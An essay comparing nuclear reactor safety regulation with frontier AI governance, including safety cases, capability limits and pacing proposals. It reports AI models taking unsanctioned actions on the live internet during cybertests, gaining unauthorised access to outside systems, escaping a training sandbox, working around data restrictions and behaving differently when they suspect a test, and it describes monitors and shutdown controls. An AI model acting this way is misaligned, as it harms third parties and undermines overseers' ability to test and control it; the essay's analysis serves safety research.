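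Another commenter suggests borrowing from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods specify unwanted outcomes and the system states that make them possible. Byrnes's argument about loopholes is weaker when something outside the AI enforces the restriction. Engineers can check a short rule such as "No traffic leaves the test network" without knowing the model's motives. Developers therefore partly meet the condition of a specified function, because they can specify narrow tasks and some external limits, but not how an agent should act when its task is open-ended.

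### The operating envelope and the prediction of behaviour

Condition 8 requires operation to begin within conservative limits, so developers need some knowledge of where the limits are. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a nuclear plant's protection system can define safe operation by pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow, without detailed sensing of the core. No one has found an equivalent set of measurements for a general-purpose model. Byrnes notes that despite years of work, every language model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to ignore its restrictions. Restrictions learned in training are therefore not dependable limits.

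Developers have more control over the model's surroundings, including its access to networks, accounts and tools. At the time of its July test, AISI routinely gave models internet access in cybersecurity tests, but it has since stopped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Withholding internet access is a conservative limit of the kind the IAEA's drafters had in mind, although AISI adopted it after the incident. A company that uses a model for one restricted job can come close to meeting the condition, but the developer of a general-purpose model with broad internet access does not meet it.

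Condition 5 requires an analysis, supported by measurements, showing that the safety margins can absorb the remaining uncertainty. For the AP600's cooling system, Westinghouse had equations that predicted the flow in several different test rigs. AI developers mostly have observed frequencies rather than equations like these. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 11% to 35%. This rate is for one model in one test, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, and no theory predicts how it would change in other conditions.

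A small change in a task might change a model's behaviour a great deal. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and thought that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. If so, the difference between a hard task and an impossible one may be a cliff edge. AISI also said that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the models' behaviour. Frontier developers do not meet the condition that behaviour be predictable, and without a predictive model they have little basis for calculating a safety margin.

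### Tests that represent real use

Condition 3 requires adequate tests before a design enters service. Some people expect AI developers to satisfy it by trial and error, since models improve gradually and each version provides experience for the next. Byrnes objects that this works only without distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and use. Developers can test an AI safely only while it lacks the opportunity to do great damage. He compares this to checking whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. Successful small tests would not show whether the full-size weapon was safe.

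A commenter replied that engineers should aim at narrower targets, such as a 99.99% success rate on one task, just as car engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars create for society. Byrnes answered that his objection would apply even to a single car. Engineers who had tested it only on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 km/h would not know how it handled at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which is dependable performance in a given situation, from robustness, which is dependable performance when the situation changes. He accepts that language models can be made very reliable but considers them much less robust.

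High reliability is easier to demonstrate by testing for a narrow AI function than for a reactor. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a 99.99% success rate takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer can easily run a language model that many times, whereas the world's reactors would need decades to accumulate as many reactor-years. The commenter is therefore right about tasks whose inputs in use resemble those in the tests, such as sorting a plant's maintenance reports. But running more trials does not make them more representative, so Byrnes is right about agents that work for long periods in settings their developers cannot reproduce.

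Understanding can sometimes make up for an unrepresentative test. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there, but it worked the first time because they understood it well enough to extrapolate from tests of heat, radiation and vibration. Byrnes regards such understanding as a bare minimum for AGI, though he does not know how to achieve it. He suspects that the specification and tests would have to concern the AI's motives more than its individual actions. He and Achiam both want the discipline of high-reliability engineering, but Byrnes doubts that writing long specifications will provide it.

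Unlike pumps and pipes, frontier models may behave differently when they appear to be in a test. In the simulated versions of AISI's test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

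Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Good behaviour is then weaker evidence, since a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. In an experiment with the transcript of a separate incident, Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

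Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the most serious cases. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases outside cybersecurity testing, in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or wrongly submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Overall, developers partly meet the condition of representative tests. Their tests work well for narrow tasks and can expose bad behaviour, but good results are weak evidence about how agents will behave in unfamiliar settings.

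### Tests whose failures stay contained

The AP600 test rigs used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, so a failed test could not have released radioactive material. AI testers have no such substitute because they need to observe the behaviour of the model itself. They have to make the test environment harmless instead, and in 2026 they repeatedly failed to.

AISI had deliberately left its test connected to the internet. The passages of its technical report that Willison quotes report 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open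 internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, so the incidents are also a small example of how a shared source can spread a fault.

AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is ordinary safety engineering and does not depend on solving Byrnes's problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

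Testers did not meet the containment condition in the summer of 2026 but have since moved towards meeting it. Achiam's advice is most useful here because isolating a network is a well-understood task with a clear specification. Isolation becomes harder when a test needs realistic access to the outside world, since more realism usually means more ways to cause harm.

### Fixed versions and monitoring in service

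Condition 4 requires the evidence to refer to one frozen configuration. A developer can easily meet part of this condition by freezing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any retraining then requires new tests. Adelard warns that changing the training data or the model can alter behaviour unpredictably, even on inputs unrelated to the reason for the change. A developer who corrects one fault therefore cannot assume that the other test results still hold.

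The weights are also only part of the configuration. AISI and Anthropic both ran their cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that accompany released models. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the system tested differs from the one the public uses. In service, the model will also be used with new tools and web pages. Developers therefore partly meet the condition. They could hardly meet it at all with a model that kept learning in use, as Byrnes expects future AI to do, because the model would soon differ from the version they had tested.

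Developers can store what a model reads and writes, so they can monitor it on a scale that no reactor operator could match. But a complete record does not guarantee prompt detection. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic took far longer to find one of its four incidents, which occurred in January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. This preparation for outside review, which condition 7 requires, therefore helped uncover the incident.

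Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Developers partly meet condition 9 as well. The search provides considerable evidence, but the condition requires the operator to compare a design's behaviour with what its designers predicted. Without a precise prediction, monitors can only look for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already thought of.

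Using one Claude model to check another also raises the problem of shared faults, which condition 6 addresses. If both models have learned the same mistaken idea of what is acceptable, the reviewer may miss the cases it should report. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that, because a data centre would run many AI agents, engineers could build a reliable system from unreliable agents by having some catch the errors of others. That works to the extent that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model share their faults, as reactors of one design do.

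## What should follow when no proven practice exists

### From the principle to a restriction on use

Applied to AI, the principle of proven engineering practices leads to a short argument:

1. A technology that can do grave harm should enter service only on the basis of proven practice, or after qualification.
2. Frontier AI has no proven practice for preventing such harm.
3. Nobody has qualified it.
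4. So nobody should use it where its failure would be grave.

AI companies have accepted something close to the second premise. When two senior staff left OpenAI in May 2024 with complaints about safety, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI (Neowin, *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). The third premise is fair for open-ended agents, because developers cannot yet predict their behaviour, but less so for a narrow model behind a conventional controller.

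The argument's first premise is about a technology, but its conclusion is about uses of that technology. This difference matters little for reactors, which do much the same job everywhere. A language model, however, may draft letters in one office and switch power lines in another, and under the graded approach only the second use requires evidence as strong as that expected in nuclear safety. The argument therefore does not support a general ban on AI.

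But an agent's assigned task is a poor guide to the harm it could do. In AISI's July test, the model was told to retrieve data from a simulated network and attacked a real software project. It is safer to classify a use by what the system can reach if it misbehaves and by who can give it instructions. A public chatbot able to help someone make a pathogen is a grave use, even if nearly all its customers use it for harmless things such as finding recipes.

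### Whether training and internal use count as service

Nuclear regulators require a demonstration of safety before commissioning because a reactor's core can melt during commissioning tests, before the plant sells any electricity.

OpenAI's own rules have moved in this direction. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold it also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers external deployment and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how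 OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs. The smaller runs served as a kind of prototype, though, as is usual with scaled-down tests, their results may not carry over to the largest run.

Training resembles commissioning when a failure could escape the training environment, as has sometimes happened. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Internal use can be just as serious, because an agent that works on its developer's code may be able to alter the safeguards or the next model. The argument therefore covers both training and internal use,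 unless the developer can show that the containment holds.

### How the first reactor qualified

The first premise allows new technology that has been qualified, even when no proven practice exists. But the builders of the first reactor had no codes to qualify it against, so what they did have is worth examining.

In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite blocks with uranium set into them, under the stands of a university sports ground. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, a steady source of neutrons produces a population proportional to 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. At k = 0.9 the population is ten times what the source alone would give, and at k = 0.95 it is twenty times. At k = 1, the critical point, the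 reaction sustains itself.

The reciprocal of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as the pile approaches the critical point. The team measured the count as the stack grew, plotted its reciprocal and extended the trend to zero. This let them predict, while the pile was still safely below the critical point, that it would go critical at about the 57th layer.

On 2 December a physicist, George Weil, drew out the last control rod in stages. Before each stage Fermi predicted how far the neutron count would rise before levelling off, and the team checked the prediction before going on. At the final stage he correctly predicted that the count would not level off. They let the pile reach about half a watt and shut it down the same afternoon. The team could also stop it with an automatic safety rod, a second emergency rod on a rope, or a cadmium solution held ready by men standing by. Just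 above the critical point, the power also climbs slowly enough for people to react, because a little under 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge with a delay of up to a minute or so.

So the team met several of the ten conditions before anyone had written them down. It made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, took small steps, used diverse safeguards and started at low power. It did badly on other conditions, as nobody independent reviewed the experiment, and Arthur Compton, who led the project, approved a site in the middle of Chicago without asking the university's president. Wartime urgency may excuse these lapses, but they aren't a model for other projects.

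Chicago Pile-1 is good evidence that a technology can be qualified without existing codes. The example is less reassuring for AI developers, because Fermi could measure a quantity at safe levels and knew from theory the value at which the danger began. AI developers can forecast some measures of a model's ability from smaller models, but they have no theory for calculating the value at which a model becomes able and inclined to escape its controls.

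### Lock-in and delay

Another criticism is that a preference for proven technology favors whatever came first. The economist Robin Cowan made this case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The American navy chose light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, for its submarines. That choice gave them an early lead in civilian power. Each new plant added experience, which made the next one cheaper and more predictable, and rival designs never had the same chance to improve. Light water may not have been the best choice, but its head start eventually made a fair comparison impossible.

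Cowan explains lock-in mainly by economics, so it would occur without any safety rule. But a regulator who accepts operating experience as evidence favours designs that already have it. The remedy is to fund prototypes and test programmes for rival designs, since the IAEA and the NRC accept evidence from both. Frontier AI already has a lock-in problem, because the leading companies train their models in broadly the same way and settled on that method without proof that it was safe. Requiring qualification could even help an alternative whose behaviour was easier to verify.

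Delay is the more serious drawback. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die because approval is slow, and nobody will be able to tell which deaths the delay caused.

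Nuclear regulators are under similar pressure, partly because AI companies want electricity for their data centres. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, the safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that the resulting push to fast-track reactor licensing threatens standards that took decades to establish. The recent American reforms support part of their concern because they limit the time and scope of reviews, but applicants must still meet the existing test for unproven designs. Keeping that test is right, because a regulator can hire more reviewers, answer sooner and drop duplicated work without accepting weaker evidence.

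### Waiting for understanding

The strictest conclusion is that developers should stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that because a model's abilities and drives are grown through training rather than designed, nobody can ensure that a superintelligence would want what its makers intended. Tests on weaker systems would not settle whether it did, because the first real test would be the first system able to overpower humanity, and nobody could correct a failure afterwards. A reader can accept the engineering point, that the available tests cannot represent the conditions of use, without sharing their near-certainty of disaster.

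Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. The objection is fair, and the burden of proof matters here. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but under the IAEA's rule a company would not start while it was unsure whether AI could be built safely.

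A better objection to waiting is that a halt could stop the research people are waiting for. Westinghouse learned about passive cooling from its test rigs, and Fermi learned from a series of smaller piles. Some facts about highly capable models may appear only in highly capable models. However, researchers are far from explaining existing models, so they would not run out of work soon.

### Learning through gradual use

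Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the necessary practice to develop through use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and argue that its effects depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is slow, especially where safety is at stake. This would give society time to find faults and adapt. They prefer resilience-building policies to drastic intervention. OpenAI long held a related view. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company decided that putting the technology into many hands would quickly expose its flaws.

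Most engineering fields developed their codes by learning from failures in use, and this works when the failures are modest. Public use of AI models has exposed many jailbreaks that no test team would have found. The approach works badly where a single failure would be intolerable, because the safety record looks good until the accident. AI developers may also be moving on too fast to learn, as American utilities did when they scaled up their reactors. If a developer replaces its model every few months, most of its experience is with models it no longer sells.

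The slow spread of AI through the economy is also weaker protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. The unsanctioned actions of 2026 happened in tests and internal use, so they did not depend on hospitals or power companies adopting AI. Gradual use can qualify AI for tasks where people can notice and repair mistakes, and developers may then extend it to similar tasks. But gradual use alone cannot justify moving to tasks where mistakes would have grave consequences.

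### A safety case for each system

Developers could instead argue for the safety of each system separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a safety case should state its objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the arguments convince them. In its example, a risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or more. By the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. Running a million copies at once would not cut this to 30 years, because the copies would share the same faults.

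Buhl and colleagues argued instead that the models of 2024 were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That was reasonable at the time, but the argument becomes weaker as models improve, and OpenAI's evidence about Astra suggests that it is now ceasing to hold in cybersecurity. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for more dangerous systems.

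Specialists in safety engineering have criticised how AI researchers adapted safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, where they were meant to accompany a system from early design to decommissioning. Most safety cases for frontier AI are started when the model is finished, and the claim that it is safe to release rests on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of its safety case. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already taken.

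OpenAI has since moved the safety case to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the company's guidelines. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In November, OpenAI published its wider precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include training without an internet connection, an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet anyway, and a system that can halt a research job's output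 within 35 seconds of an order.

This provides much of what Feakins and colleagues asked for, and the dissenting report is a good defence against paper safety. One remaining weakness is that the people with the veto, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, work for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear safety case goes to a regulator who can refuse it. Another is that OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. OpenAI has chosen to continue with a weaker document, although the rule on unproven designs, taken literally, would require it to wait.

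### Limits on capability and pace

Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The idea resembles a conservative operating envelope that is widened as evidence comes in. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

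They suggested perplexity as the common measure, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the week before. Perplexity is calculated from a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next fragment of text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomed shared measures but found three drawbacks in perplexity.

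Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

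Kaplan would also track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems closest to what matters, since Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Unlike k, which has a critical point at 1, none of the measures has a known critical point. Any limit would therefore have to be a cautious guess, and its safety would depend on the evidence required to raise it.

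Amodei also proposes limiting speed. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for a legal requirement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Such pauses give testers time, but a waiting period ends on a set date, even if the tests have not produced the evidence that qualification would require.

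Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. The companies say they want legislation too, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Neither proposal had become law when the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December 2026. Schiff's bill is closer to the nuclear rule because a developer would need someone else's permission.

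### How far reactor regulation transfers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, treaties and proposals for an international agency, and these often conclude that direct copying would fail because software is harder to detect and count than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments disagree about the danger. The works on domestic safety regulation are more optimistic. They recommend that developers show in advance that risks stay below set thresholds, that a single external body have clear oversight powers, and that companies report predefined types of incidents.

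Some of that optimism may come from the selection, since Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. But the division is plausible, because monitoring a rival state's software is a different problem from inspecting a domestic company that needs a licence to operate. Procedures of reactor regulation such as independent review and the applicant's burden of proof do not depend on the physics of reactors, but AI engineers will have to write their own technical codes because the nuclear codes depend on that physics.

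Copying nuclear liability law for AI could do harm. Nuclear law often makes the operator alone liable for an accident and caps what it must pay, and some of the works Hatz reviewed examine this as a precedent for AI. A cap makes a new industry easier to insure, but it also leaves the company with less to lose from a catastrophe. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable under existing law for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with every new safety rule.
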